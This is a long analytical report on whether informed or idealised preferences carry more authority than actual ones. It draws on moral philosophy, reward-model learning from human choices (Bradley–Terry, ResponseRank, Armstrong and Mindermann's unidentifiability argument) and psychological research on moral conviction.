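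One proposed explanation is that Smith also dislikes the possible versions of himself who don't care about justice. He answers that a version of him who cares only for himself would dislike the actual Smith, and that the two dislikes look arbitrary when compared. Adding a second layer of dislike doesn't remove the arbitrariness, just as adding second-order desires didn't help Frankfurt.

Smith's solution is that disapproving of someone, unlike disliking him, involves thinking that he has made a mistake, which makes sense only if reason requires moral concern. Lewis thought that counting a disposition to value the right things as part of rationality would merely "juggle terms". Smith admits that if reason does not require moral concern, then strictly speaking every claim that an act is right is false, unless people revise what they mean by "right".

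### Ranking desires by worth

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought Frankfurt had left out the most important part of reflection. In *Responsibility for Self* (1976, also in Watson's anthology), he contrasts a "simple weigher" with a "strong evaluator". The simple weigher can think carefully about his desires. For example, he may put off lunch when he is hungry so that he can both swim and eat. For him, wanting something is enough to make it good, and he gives it up only when circumstances prevent him from having it along with something he wants more.

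A strong evaluator also ranks desires by their worth, as noble or base, brave or cowardly. She may refuse to run from danger even if running would not deprive her of any other pleasure. She wants to be courageous, and courage partly consists in resisting the impulse to run, so she cannot satisfy both desires by rescheduling, as the swimmer can by eating lunch late. She can rank the impulse to run lowest in worth even if it is her strongest desire.

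Taylor's most detailed example is a man who can't stop eating cream cakes. He sees his struggle as a matter of dignity and degradation until somebody persuades him that it is really about his cholesterol and whether he can climb the stairs. He still aims to stop eating cake, but Taylor thinks his motive has changed, because the shame has either gone or turned into something else. How people describe what matters to them partly shapes what they want. But Taylor insists that such descriptions can be deluded. The man's talk of degradation might hide an infantile fear of losing his parents' love, or his talk of cholesterol might be a failure of nerve.

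Taylor can therefore answer Watson's objection. A person can be wrong about a judgement of worth and so has a reason to look again, which means the judgement isn't just another competing desire. Its authority doesn't come from her choosing it, either. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the French Resistance. In Sartre's view, he can only choose. Taylor agrees that he may just have to pick one, but argues that he has a dilemma only because both claims have a hold on him before he chooses. If his choice created them, he could end his distress by declaring one of them void, or have an equally grievous dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream.

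This counts against Carlsmith's view that an idealised self has authority only over someone who chooses to defer to it, at least where the advice concerns what that person owes to others. The objection is weaker in Ines's case, because she does not owe it to anyone to become a teacher.

This answer requires Taylor to explain what judgements of worth are about. He says people who question their deepest evaluations have no fixed yardstick or neutral language for comparing the alternatives. They have only an unstructured sense of what is important, and putting that sense into words changes it. If the man's description alters his motives, it is hard to say what the description would have to match to be correct.

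People can also go badly wrong when they judge in terms of worth. A man brought up on a code of honour may sincerely think it noble to kill his sister's lover and base to forgive him, and further facts about the lover might not change his mind. Watson and Taylor can answer this objection only if judgements of worth can be right or wrong, and in these essays neither says enough about what would make such judgements right.

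### Standing one's ground

Enoch looks for a difference in authority in another way, by asking how people should treat each other when they disagree. He makes this argument in *How Objectivity Matters* and in his 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*. Suppose two friends can afford only one scoop of ice cream, and one wants chocolate while the other wants vanilla. In an interview with 3:AM, *shameless realism goes robust*, Enoch says they should compromise, perhaps by ordering strawberry if it is both friends' second choice.

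Disagreements about facts seem different. In an example that Björnsson and Francén Olinder discuss in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, two people have to defuse a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, and the other wrongly thinks they should cut the blue one, which would set off the bomb. The first person shouldn't agree to toss a coin. Now suppose two researchers are choosing between methods for an experiment on animals, and the slightly cheaper method causes serious suffering. It seems acceptable for the researcher who thinks the suffering matters to insist on the other method. Enoch concludes that a moral disagreement is more like the one about the wires than the one about the ice cream.

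Enoch uses this to argue against subjectivism. If moral judgements only reported preferences, the researchers' conflict would be a clash of preferences, and the one who objects to the suffering should settle it impartially. But she may stand her ground, so moral judgements must do more than report preferences. Enoch grants that nobody holds such a crude view, but he thinks the argument extends to any theory that makes moral truth depend on people's responses, and to expressivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval rather than beliefs.

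According to Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, Enoch requires compromise over ice cream because someone who insisted on chocolate would be treating his preference as more important just because it was his. Enoch restricts the argument to cases where standing firm would have no seriously bad consequences and the mere fact of disagreement doesn't undermine the person's justification for her view.

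Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't obviously help idealised preferences, because Enoch exempts only beliefs about independent facts from compromise. Someone who has tasted every flavour and still prefers chocolate has an informed liking, but this alone hardly seems to entitle him to the whole scoop.

Manne and Sobel (2014), in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that clashes of preference generally call for compromise. If you own two watches and I have none, and each of us wants both, you don't owe me one. If I want Syracuse to beat Cornell at lacrosse and you want the opposite, neither of us is under any pressure to become indifferent.

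Enoch allows that his principle has exceptions, and even that they may outnumber the cases where it holds. He could limit the principle to people who need to act together. But then he would be comparing moral disagreements with a small and special class of preferences, and the need to cooperate might explain the compromise. He prefers to reply that the pressure to be impartial is always present but often outweighed. Manne and Sobel find no evidence for this, and the lacrosse match makes it hard to believe.

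### Three pairs of cases

Manne and Sobel propose that, in any sort of disagreement, people may stand their ground when it is particularly important that they get their way, either to them personally or in some more general sense. To test this explanation against Enoch's, they compare pairs of about equally important conflicts, one over preferences and the other over morality.

The first pair of cases begins with Enoch's example of two people who want to spend the afternoon together, one at a film and the other playing tennis. In the second version, they have agreed to volunteer, but one thinks they should help an amateur film society and the other an organisation that gives tennis lessons to troubled youths. They agree on the facts and on which would be more fun, their preferences are equally strong, and they differ only about which cause is morally more valuable. Manne and Sobel think that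 insisting on one's own choice would be just as unreasonable in the second version as in the first.

This pair is their most successful, because it shows that people should sometimes compromise over a purely moral disagreement. They also give a similar case with much higher stakes, in which two people can save a child only by agreeing on a method, and each thinks a different method would be slightly better morally. Surely the two should toss a coin, because very little depends on which of them gets their way.

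In the first version of the second pair, two people must choose a joint course of action but disagree about whether it is wrong to cause dogs serious pain. In the second version, they want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to torture a dog. Nearly everyone would say that the person who objects to the cruelty may stand her ground in both versions. To rule out moral disagreement in the second, Manne and Sobel suppose that the would-be torturer fully agrees that torturing dogs is wrong and wants to do it because it is wrong. Enoch has to allow that such a person is possible, because he holds that people can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it.

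The pair is less damaging to Enoch than it looks. When the tennis player insists, she can appeal to the fact that torturing the dog is wrong, not just to her preference for tennis. Enoch could say that she is relying on a moral truth, and her friend's agreement about it hardly weakens her position.

The third pair concerns Jack and Jill, a married couple who share their evening meals and have so far eaten no meat or fish. In the first version, both have concluded that eating shrimp is permissible. Jack finds shrimp delicious and wants to add it to their meals, while Jill finds it disgusting and doesn't. In the second version, both find shrimp delicious, but Jill still believes that eating it is wrong. Manne and Sobel stipulate that Jack's and Jill's preferences are equally strong in both versions. They think that in both, Jill may insist on her preference and Jack may not insist on his.

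They explain this by saying that being able to veto what you eat matters a good deal, and being able to eat anything you like matters much less. They make the same point about sex, where the person who says no takes precedence even if both people's preferences are equally strong. So one preference can take priority over another of equal strength without resting on a moral belief. Nothing in the story makes Jill better informed than Jack, either.

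It is hard to say what importance is. If it were simply strength of preference, Jack's preference would be as important as Jill's. It seems to come from something like a right to decide what goes into one's own body, which is a moral consideration even when the couple have no moral disagreement. Enoch might welcome that. Manne and Sobel admit that a crude subjectivist may have no notion of importance except importance to somebody, and they leave open whether more refined theories can supply one. They also rely on their own reactions to the cases and recognise that other people's might differ, which surveys could test.

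### Accounting for the difference without independent facts

Sinclair tries to explain importance in psychological terms. He describes attitudes that a person endorses on reflection, resists changing, considers very important, and hopes others will come to share. An environmentalist's concern for wilderness might be one. He measures importance by how strongly the concern motivates the person and how widely it pervades her motivation. Someone with such a concern wouldn't treat it like a preference for tennis, and Sinclair thinks she may sometimes refuse to stake it on a coin toss. He compares her to a nation in a dispute over a small river island that is central to its national identity. Even if no fact settles who should have the island, both nations may hold out, perhaps until they find a better solution such as joint sovereignty.

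This gives expressivists a psychological difference between moral attitudes and mere preferences, consisting of strength, endorsement and stability. But in the island example both sides may stand firm, whereas most people would say that only one of the researchers may. The one who favours the cheaper method could be just as committed if, for instance, he believes passionately that nothing should slow research down. To say that he may not stand firm, Sinclair needs a further moral judgement that animal suffering matters more. He can make one, since expressivists make moral judgements like everybody else, but it doesn't follow from his psychological conditions.

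Björnsson and Francén Olinder have a simpler explanation. They suggest that anyone who judges an action right thereby judges that it gives due weight to what each affected person wants and has at stake. Someone who insists on tennis gives her own preference extra weight because it is hers, whereas someone who insists on the humane experiment believes she has already given everyone's preferences due weight. It would be odd for her to then count her conclusion as one more preference. Björnsson and Francén Olinder add that people may have moral attitudes largely because such attitudes help them cooperate, and an attitude that serves to settle conflicts between preferences couldn't do so if people treated it as just another preference.

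This is a good reply to the objection that a moral attitude is just one more competing attitude, because it gives the moral attitude a different role without placing it on a higher level. But the reply doesn't extend to idealised preferences as such, because someone who is perfectly informed about films and tennis may still not have considered what her friend wants.

### Well-informed against poorly informed

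Manne and Sobel think information can affect who should give way. They point out that Enoch's factual examples favour one side, since the person who may insist on the red wire is correct and better justified than her partner. A fair comparison with preferences would also favour one side. Preferences can't be true, but they can be better or worse informed, and so more or less accurate about what the person really wants. When a well-informed preference conflicts with a poorly informed one, they feel much less pressure to treat the two equally.

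Suppose Maya and Tom are spending the evening together. Maya wants to play tennis, with a strength of 3. Tom wants to see a film, with a strength of 9, because he thinks it is a comedy. It is actually a drama about a famine, and if he knew this he would prefer tennis, with a strength of 4. Maya has seen the film, but Tom refuses to hear anything about a film before he sees it.

The film wins by 6 if they add up their preferences as they stand, but tennis wins by 7 if they use informed preferences. A coin toss would give them an even chance of an evening that neither would enjoy. Tom's case wouldn't improve if he wanted to see the film twice as much, because he would still want the comedy he imagines it to be. But if he knew what the film was and his preference for it was still a 9, Maya would have a good reason to let him have his way. *Robust realism* (2026), a handout for an ethics course,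 similarly questions whether people need an impartial solution when one of them has a vastly more intense preference.

Here, then, information affects whether Tom's preference for this film should count at all, while strength affects how much an accurate preference should count against someone else's.

Enoch objected in conversation that the comparison with beliefs is imperfect. If one person's belief is correct, anyone who disagrees is wrong, but one person's informed preference doesn't make another's defective. Manne and Sobel accept this, but answer that standing one's ground over a fact also requires being better justified than the other person, so it is fair to compare a better-informed preference with a worse-informed one. This answer works for Maya and Tom as described. But if Tom learned all about the film and still wanted to see it, information would give neither an advantage, whereas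 two people who disagree about a wire can't both be right however much they know.

The claim also depends on the dispute about why anyone should idealise. Manne and Sobel acknowledge in a footnote that their argument would be weaker if Enoch were right that subjectivists have no principled reason to prefer informed desires. Sobel's reason is that information makes a want match its object. This applies to Tom, who wants a comedy that isn't showing. But an actualist could reach the same verdict by noting that Tom wants to laugh and this film won't make him laugh. Enoch could reach it too, if he thinks the evening would be bad for Tom and informed wants are a better guide to such facts. The example therefore supports giving information some weight in a conflict, but it doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

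People would be more likely to disagree about whether a better-informed preference should prevail if the information changed what someone wanted for its own sake. Imagine a man who has heard a hundred operas and wants to take his friend to another. She has never heard one and wants to watch football, which she knows well and enjoys. If she went, she would love the opera and never again choose football over it. His preference is better informed, but it is far from clear that he may insist on it, because she isn't mistaken about football.

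## What choices reveal, and tests that would separate the two

A friend who has never heard an opera always chooses football over it. Her choices show that she prefers football, but not how strongly, or whether she would still prefer it after an evening at the opera. Machines that learn from human choices have both problems. Better measurement helps them learn how strong a preference is, but not whether it would change with experience.

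### Strength and consistency

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry rule, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. If a person is choosing between A and B, the rule gives the chance that she picks A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

Here d is the difference in utility, or how much more she values A than B, and β is how consistently she chooses the option she values more. If either is 0, she picks each option half the time. If β is very large, she almost never picks the option she values less. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule.

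Choices do not reveal the absolute level of utilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that adding the same amount to every utility leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so utilities of 3 and 0 predict the same choices as 103 and 100. This is harmless because nobody needs to know the absolute level.

The other gap is more serious. The rule contains β and d only as a product, so choices can reveal only the product. If someone chooses water over an empty glass 95% of the time, βd is about 3. She might have a preference of strength 3 and a consistency of 1, a preference of strength 6 and a consistency of 0.5 because she is easily distracted, or a mild preference of strength 1 and a consistency of 3 because she chooses very carefully. All three explanations predict the same choices, however long we watch her.

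Researchers often use a convention to separate how strongly a person cares from how consistently she chooses. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on personalising AI models, requires the weights that a person gives to different qualities to add up to one. If the comparisons are varied enough, her choices then determine both her weights and her consistency. But if one person cares twice as much as another about every quality, this convention gives them identical weights and makes the one who cares more look more consistent.

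If a person is equally consistent in all her choices, an observer can compare the strengths of her preferences. Suppose she chooses water over an empty glass 95% of the time and tea over coffee 60% of the time. Her first preference is about seven times as strong as her second. Comparing two people's preferences is harder because the observer must know how consistent each person is. This is a problem for Harsanyi, who needed to add up the strengths of different people's preferences.

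Even one person may be more consistent in some comparisons than in others. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that people notice some differences much more easily than others. Judges might split evenly over two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that would take an hour to find. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The standard rule treats both as a small difference in value.

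In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right in every comparison, but a reward model trained on the results ranks B first because B's large win over C raises its score above A's.

Xing hopes to recover the values people would assign after processing all the relevant information, which are close to idealised preferences. Xing shows that choices alone can't separate these values from people's attention and their default tendencies, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. More choices of the same kind would not help.

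### Other signs of strength

How long people take to choose offers some evidence. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, and sensitivity to the same difference varied about sixfold between people. But these were judgements about angles, and people may take their time over preferences for other reasons.

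*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train reward models on such signals. The method groups comparisons so that the signal should mean the same thing within each group. For example, each annotator's comparisons can go in a separate group, since some people are slow at everything. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and trains the model to give larger differences in utility to the faster choices. Only the order matters, so the method doesn't need to assume that a choice made in half the time reflects a preference twice as strong. If a group contains a single comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule.

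In simulations, ResponseRank matched the standard method using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four human annotators compared each pair of written answers. When they used agreement among the annotators as the sign of preference strength, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points. Response times worked badly, perhaps because the annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

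We can therefore learn something about relative strength from these signals, but none of them measures how well informed a preference is. If a thirsty person reaches quickly for a glass of bleach that she thinks is water, and four other thirsty people with the same belief agree with her, ResponseRank would correctly infer a strong preference for the glass. A machine that acted on this estimate would be more confident in handing over the bleach than it would be without the estimate.

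Asking more people doesn't solve the problem if they share the mistake. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a machine that learns from several sources, each of which may deviate from an ideal judge. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the machine's total loss over K rounds with M sources is at most √(K/M) + ω, where ω caps each source's total deviation from that judge. Over 10,000 rounds, going from one source to a hundred cuts the first term from 100 to 10. If ω is 50, the second term stays at 50, and they prove that no method can avoid a loss of that order in the worst case. The theory assumes an ideal judge, so it can measure the loss from departing from the ideal but doesn't explain what makes a judge ideal.

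### Labelling the glass

Suppose the drinker's consistency is 1 and her preference for drinking over leaving the glass alone has a strength of 3. She might want the contents of this glass, whatever they are, or she might want water and think the glass contains it. Both explanations predict that she drinks about 95% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−3)) is about 0.95.

Somebody then labels the glass correctly, and she believes the label. If she wanted the contents whatever they were, d is still 3. If she wanted water, d falls to −6, because bleach is much worse for her than going thirsty. A tea drinker who prefers tea to coffee with a strength of 0.4 also learns everything relevant about both drinks, and her preference does not change.

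| | Chance of choosing it before the facts | Chance of choosing it after the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Wants this glass | 95% | 95% |
| Wants water and thinks this is water | 95% | 0.25% |
| Slightly prefers tea to coffee | 60% | 60% |

Watching her choose from unlabelled glasses a thousand times would not help us decide whether she wanted water or this particular glass. After we label the glasses, a single refusal is about 21 times as likely if she wanted water as if she wanted this glass.

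The strength of her original preference doesn't predict this result. If she were so thirsty that d was 9, she would drink from the unlabelled glass 99.99% of the time, and the label could still put her off completely.

A reversal is also better evidence than a weakening. The label might fluster her and make her choices less consistent. If her consistency fell to 0.1 while her preference stayed at 3, she would drink only 57% of the time. But inconsistency alone could never make her refuse more often than she drank. If she refused more often, either her valuation of the glass must have changed or something unrelated to its value, such as a habit of obeying labels, must be affecting her choice.

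### Wants and mistakes

Even a refusal doesn't prove that she dislikes bleach. Someone could insist that she still wants it and that the label led her to act against her own wishes. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, silly as it sounds, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A person can be described by a reward function, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces whatever the person actually does.

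The observer in their proof already knows what the person would do in every situation. In our example, this includes what she would do with a labelled glass. At least four accounts of her would still fit:

- She wants water, wants to avoid poison, and acts sensibly on her beliefs.
- She wants nothing, and everything she does is habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, including drinking from unlabelled glasses of bleach and refusing labelled ones.
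- She wants the opposite of whatever she does, and fails every time.

Choosing the simplest account would not favour the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. The last three accounts need little more than a description of her behaviour, so they are about as simple as any account can be. The sensible one also has to specify her biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

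Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible account is therefore more complicated. They also prove, assuming a reasonable programming language, that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an account of about the same complexity. So simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants to be healthy and is good at it from someone who wants to be ill and is bad at it.

A poker game shows that the problem can arise even if people are quite sensible. Alice has a very good hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She stays in, and two opposite aims could explain her choice. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards.

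Looking at how Alice reached her decision might settle the question, if we knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob. In practice, we would watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann don't recommend giving up, but they don't recommend using this shortcut on its own either, because reading her motives from her behaviour in other situations already relies on assumptions about how she makes decisions. They call these normative assumptions, and infer that people must share some of them because people often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes.

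Idealising can be seen as an assumption about when people make mistakes. If we treat the choices a person makes when calm and informed as the best sign of what she wants, we assume that she makes fewer mistakes in those conditions. Most people would accept that assumption, but they can't have got it from her behaviour alone.

### Assumptions that restore inference

A person's choices depend on her rewards, her beliefs about what her actions will lead to, and how much she cares about the future. Without further assumptions, we can't infer all three from her choices. Economists faced a version of this problem long before computer scientists did, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the work of both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

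One common assumption is that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. It fails in the bleach case, where an observer relying on it would conclude that the drinker wanted bleach, when they actually drank it by mistake. Another is that we know the value of one option in each situation, such as walking away. An observer who also knows people's beliefs and patience can then calculate the value of every other option. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly but predict badly when circumstances change.

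We can also take the rewards as known and work out the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that each server wanted to win the game. They could then infer how servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances. Most people would reason the same way about the drinker. They would assume that she doesn't want to be poisoned and, when she reaches for the glass, conclude that she doesn't know what is in it.

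Finally, researchers can watch people in more than one environment. If every clear liquid in a house is water, someone who likes water and someone who likes clear liquids will behave identically there but differently in a chemistry laboratory. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine a person's rewards, apart from an added constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides methods for choosing environments that minimise how much behaviour an observer needs to see.

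These results assume that the person understands each environment and acts nearly as well as she can in it. They help an observer work out which of several things she wants, but not whether a given choice reflects what she wants or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains however many environments the observer tries.

### Watching someone learn

Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow the person to make mistakes at first, provided she learns from them. In their example, someone tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. The observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoys them, and how much the observer can infer depends on how she learns.

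They first consider a learner whose average loss, compared with always choosing her best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. But the observer cannot, in general, find out how much she likes anything else. Someone who watches a thriller every night may hate all other films or like them just as much, and either way she has lost nothing by watching thrillers.

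An observer can find out more about a learner who keeps choosing less enjoyable options some of the time, at rates that follow a formula like the Bradley–Terry rule. As her estimates of what she enjoys become accurate, the observer can work out all her values from how often she chooses each option. Suppose she ends up watching thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. If β is 1, thrillers are worth about 1.25 more to her than comedies, and comedies about 0.69 more than documentaries. If β is 2, both differences are half as large.

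The proof therefore assumes that β is known, which brings back the original confound. The learner also has to try every option at least once. A less perfect chooser reveals more about herself because her occasional choice of a documentary is the only evidence of how she compares documentaries with other films.

This learner's eventual values resemble idealised preferences, since they are what she would prefer after enough experience. But the model assumes that her experience leads towards one fixed set of values. Ines doesn't fit this assumption, because she could end up preferring either teaching or engineering depending on what she heard first. The model also doesn't suit choices like drinking bleach, which are too dangerous to learn about through repeated experience.

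### Five candidate tests

The labelling experiment suggests how researchers might test whether a strong preference is also an informed one. The table lists five tests and the result to expect from each if an informed preference exists. Some adapt published ideas, but the full list and most of the designs were devised for this report.

| Test | Prediction | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a false belief | A preference based on the belief reverses, however strong it was, while one that doesn't depend on it stays, however weak | Adapted from the changed environments in Rawat and Rust; the glass example is constructed here |
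| Compare true information with empty persuasion | The preference responds to the information but not to the persuasion | The distinction is in Arbital and Armstrong and Mindermann; the comparison is constructed here |
| Vary the order of the facts | The person reaches the same preference in every order | Constructed here from philosophers' worries about order |
| Ask for approval before and after | The person accepts the procedure in advance and the result afterwards | The appeal to a person's own standards is in Arbital; the two stages are constructed here |
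| Forecast the change | Someone who knows the person and the facts predicts it better than someone who knows only how strong her preference is | Constructed here |

**Correcting a belief.** This test is the easiest to run but also the easiest to misread. If someone keeps drinking after seeing a label that says her glass contains bleach, she may want bleach, or she may think the label is a joke. Researchers should therefore also ask her what she thinks is in the glass. If she stops, she may just be doing what she thinks the researchers want. To check for this, they could give a control group a true but irrelevant label, such as the name of the town where the glass was made. If that label also stopped people from drinking, stopping would not be good evidence that the corrected belief had changed their choice. Even a preference that survives one correction might change after another.

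A preference might be easy to change without being badly informed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle in a game with fixed scoring. The vehicle might collect more points in one clip but make better progress towards the goal in another. Training people to judge by a particular standard changed which clips they said they preferred. Rewording the question alone also affected their answers, though not for every standard and setting. The researchers were trying to change how people turned their values into answers, not the values themselves.

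The effect of a slogan can likewise look like a change in preference strength. Suppose a slogan contains no information about tea but adds 2 to the exponent in the tea drinker's choice rule, raising it from 0.4 to 2.4. She now chooses tea 92% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would represent her preference for tea as six times as strong as before, even though the only change is that she remembers the slogan's tune.

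It is hard to decide what counts as empty. A patient who hears three vivid, true stories about a rare side effect may end up with a worse idea of the risk than she started with. But a trusted friend's insistence on a restaurant is evidence that the food is good, even though it contains no facts about the food.

Under Armstrong and Mindermann's formal criterion, a machine overrides someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. But applying the criterion requires already knowing her reward function, which is what the test was meant to reveal. They also admit that the criterion has no natural default. A machine that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational would count as overriding her too.

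To test whether the order in which people learn facts changes their preferences, researchers would have to randomly assign different people to different orders, because nobody can hear the same facts for the first time twice. Group averages can then hide effects on individuals. If hearing about teaching first attracts half the people to teaching and puts the other half off, the two groups will look the same even though order mattered to everybody. A difference between groups might also have a mundane cause, such as people being too tired to read the second file properly. Researchers also couldn't try every order, since ten facts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

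The order of questions may matter as well as the order of facts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which question order affected how people assessed their own values. This is a reason not to treat any one answer as a person's considered view, but it doesn't show that she would still be inconsistent after more careful thought.

One test is whether a person would approve of the process beforehand and of its result afterwards. Neither approval is enough on its own. Someone who has been brainwashed may be delighted with the result, but she would not have agreed to the process. A woman might gladly agree to learn all the facts about her marriage without suspecting that they would end it. If she hates the outcome, the process may have gone wrong, or she may have learned an unwelcome truth.

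The reverse case is just as hard to interpret. A man who refuses to hear about his drinking, is made to listen, and is later grateful may have been helped or worn down. People's standards of good reasoning can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann describe research in which participants said which answer to a puzzle about risky choices was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. Asking people only for their final verdict is the weakest version of the test, because the process itself may have caused them to approve. In much the same way, nobody should take the pill that makes murder seem right just because they would approve of murder afterwards.

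If an informed preference is a fact about a person now, a forecaster who knows her well should be able to predict it before she gets the information. A forecaster who knows only that she drinks from an unlabelled glass of bleach 95% of the time will predict 95% after it is labelled. One who knows that she wants water will predict 0.25%. The researchers should also include tea drinkers, because a forecaster who always expects people to change their minds would do very well with bleach and badly with tea. Forecasters must keep their predictions from the person, because she may try to live up to them. Asking people afterwards whether they regret a choice is easier, but by then they know how it turned out.

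A good forecast of how someone's preferences will change doesn't show that the change is an improvement. Advertisers can forecast the effects of empty slogans, and a cult leader may know exactly what a recruit will believe after a month. A bad forecast also shows little, since the forecaster may not know the person well.

### Definition and authority

If the drinker passes every test, she refuses the glass once she believes the label, ignores slogans, gives the same answer whatever order she hears the facts in, approves of the procedure and the result, and does what her sister predicted. Her actual and informed preferences then depend on different facts, and we can't infer one from the strength of the other. This difference in definition would hold for a real person as well as in an imagined case, but it isn't evidence of two kinds of mental state, since only a belief has changed.

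The tests don't settle the question of authority, because they predict what she will do and say, not what she has reason to do. Subhan could accept every result and still maintain that she has swapped one want for another. The cannibal aliens could also pass the tests, and Obert would still think they were mistaken.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's view that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further assumption. The test results also describe only how things are. An idealiser who infers "it would be bad for her to drink it" from "she would refuse the glass if she knew" has to assume that informed wants determine what is good for a person. An actualist would appeal instead to the fact that she wants water. Both arguments lead to the right advice, and we can't use the tests to choose between them.

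Of the five tests, asking for approval comes closest to showing that informed preferences have authority, because people can choose to be guided by them. The woman who wants to watch football hasn't made that choice, so even if researchers proved that one evening at the opera would make her love it for life, her friend would still have to persuade her to go.

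## Surveys of moral conviction and attitude strength

The woman who would rather watch football than opera probably doesn't think opera fans are doing anything wrong, even if she loves football. If she opposed the death penalty just as strongly, she might well think its supporters were doing something wrong. For about two decades, psychologists have been asking whether moral attitudes are simply strong attitudes or something else. Their surveys provide evidence on whether the attitudes people already hold differ psychologically, as Watson's distinction between valuing and wanting implies.

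Psychologists use "attitude strength" to mean more than strength of preference. *Attitude Strength* (2023) adopts the standard definition, by which a strong attitude lasts, resists change, and affects how a person thinks and behaves. Researchers predict which attitudes will be strong from other features, such as extremity (how far the attitude is from neutral), importance to the person, and certainty. Of these, extremity is closest to strength of preference. A tea drinker may be certain that she likes tea, and will probably still like it next year, even though her liking is neither extreme nor important to her.

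### Letting people say what is moral

To measure moral conviction, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, typically asks people how far their feelings about an issue such as gun control are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". They answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research.

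Her group doesn't decide in advance which issues are moral. They criticise a study of the 2004 American presidential election that classed abortion and gay marriage as moral issues and the Iraq war as a non-moral one, without asking voters how they saw them. Some people favour legal abortion mainly because they want a backstop against unwanted pregnancy, while others take their position from their church. When another team asked people to sort 40 issues into moral and non-moral ones, there was no issue that everyone called moral.

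This method relies on people knowing why they hold their attitudes. Taylor's cake eater, who talks about dignity but may really fear losing his parents' love, would score highly for moral conviction whichever explanation was true.

Skitka's group predicts that moral convictions will differ from conventions as well as tastes. Americans think it is wrong to drive on the left in the United States but fine in Britain, because the rule exists only to coordinate traffic. Someone with a moral conviction against torture would think it wrong in both countries, whatever the law allowed.

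### Keeping away from people who disagree

Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005) tested whether knowing that someone holds an attitude as a moral conviction helps predict what she will do, beyond knowing how strong the attitude is. They asked people about abortion, capital punishment, marijuana and nuclear power, and about how much social distance they wanted from someone who disagreed with them.

People with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them. According to a passage quoted in *Do Ethical Attitudes Shape Political Behaviours?*, this held after the researchers controlled for gender, age, and the attitude's extremity, importance and centrality. When people had little moral conviction about an issue, they tolerated an opponent more in a distant relationship than in a close one. For instance, a football lover might hesitate to marry someone who hates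 the game but not mind having a dentist who does. People with strong convictions wanted to avoid opponents even in distant relationships.

The researchers also measured physical distance. Students who expected to talk to someone in favour of abortion rights chose where to sit. Those who disagreed with this person sat farther away if they had stronger moral convictions about abortion. This again held when the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength. The seating measure is useful because a student who exaggerates her convictions on a questionnaire won't necessarily sit farther away too.

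In the last of the four studies, groups had to agree on a procedure for settling an issue. Groups whose members disagreed about an issue of moral conviction were less cooperative and more defensive than groups discussing issues on which people had strong but non-moral views. Groups discussing a moral issue also found it harder to agree on a procedure, even when all their members were on the same side. They may have been reluctant to accept any procedure that could produce what they considered the wrong answer. But this study compared different issues, and students may have had more practice arguing about some than others.

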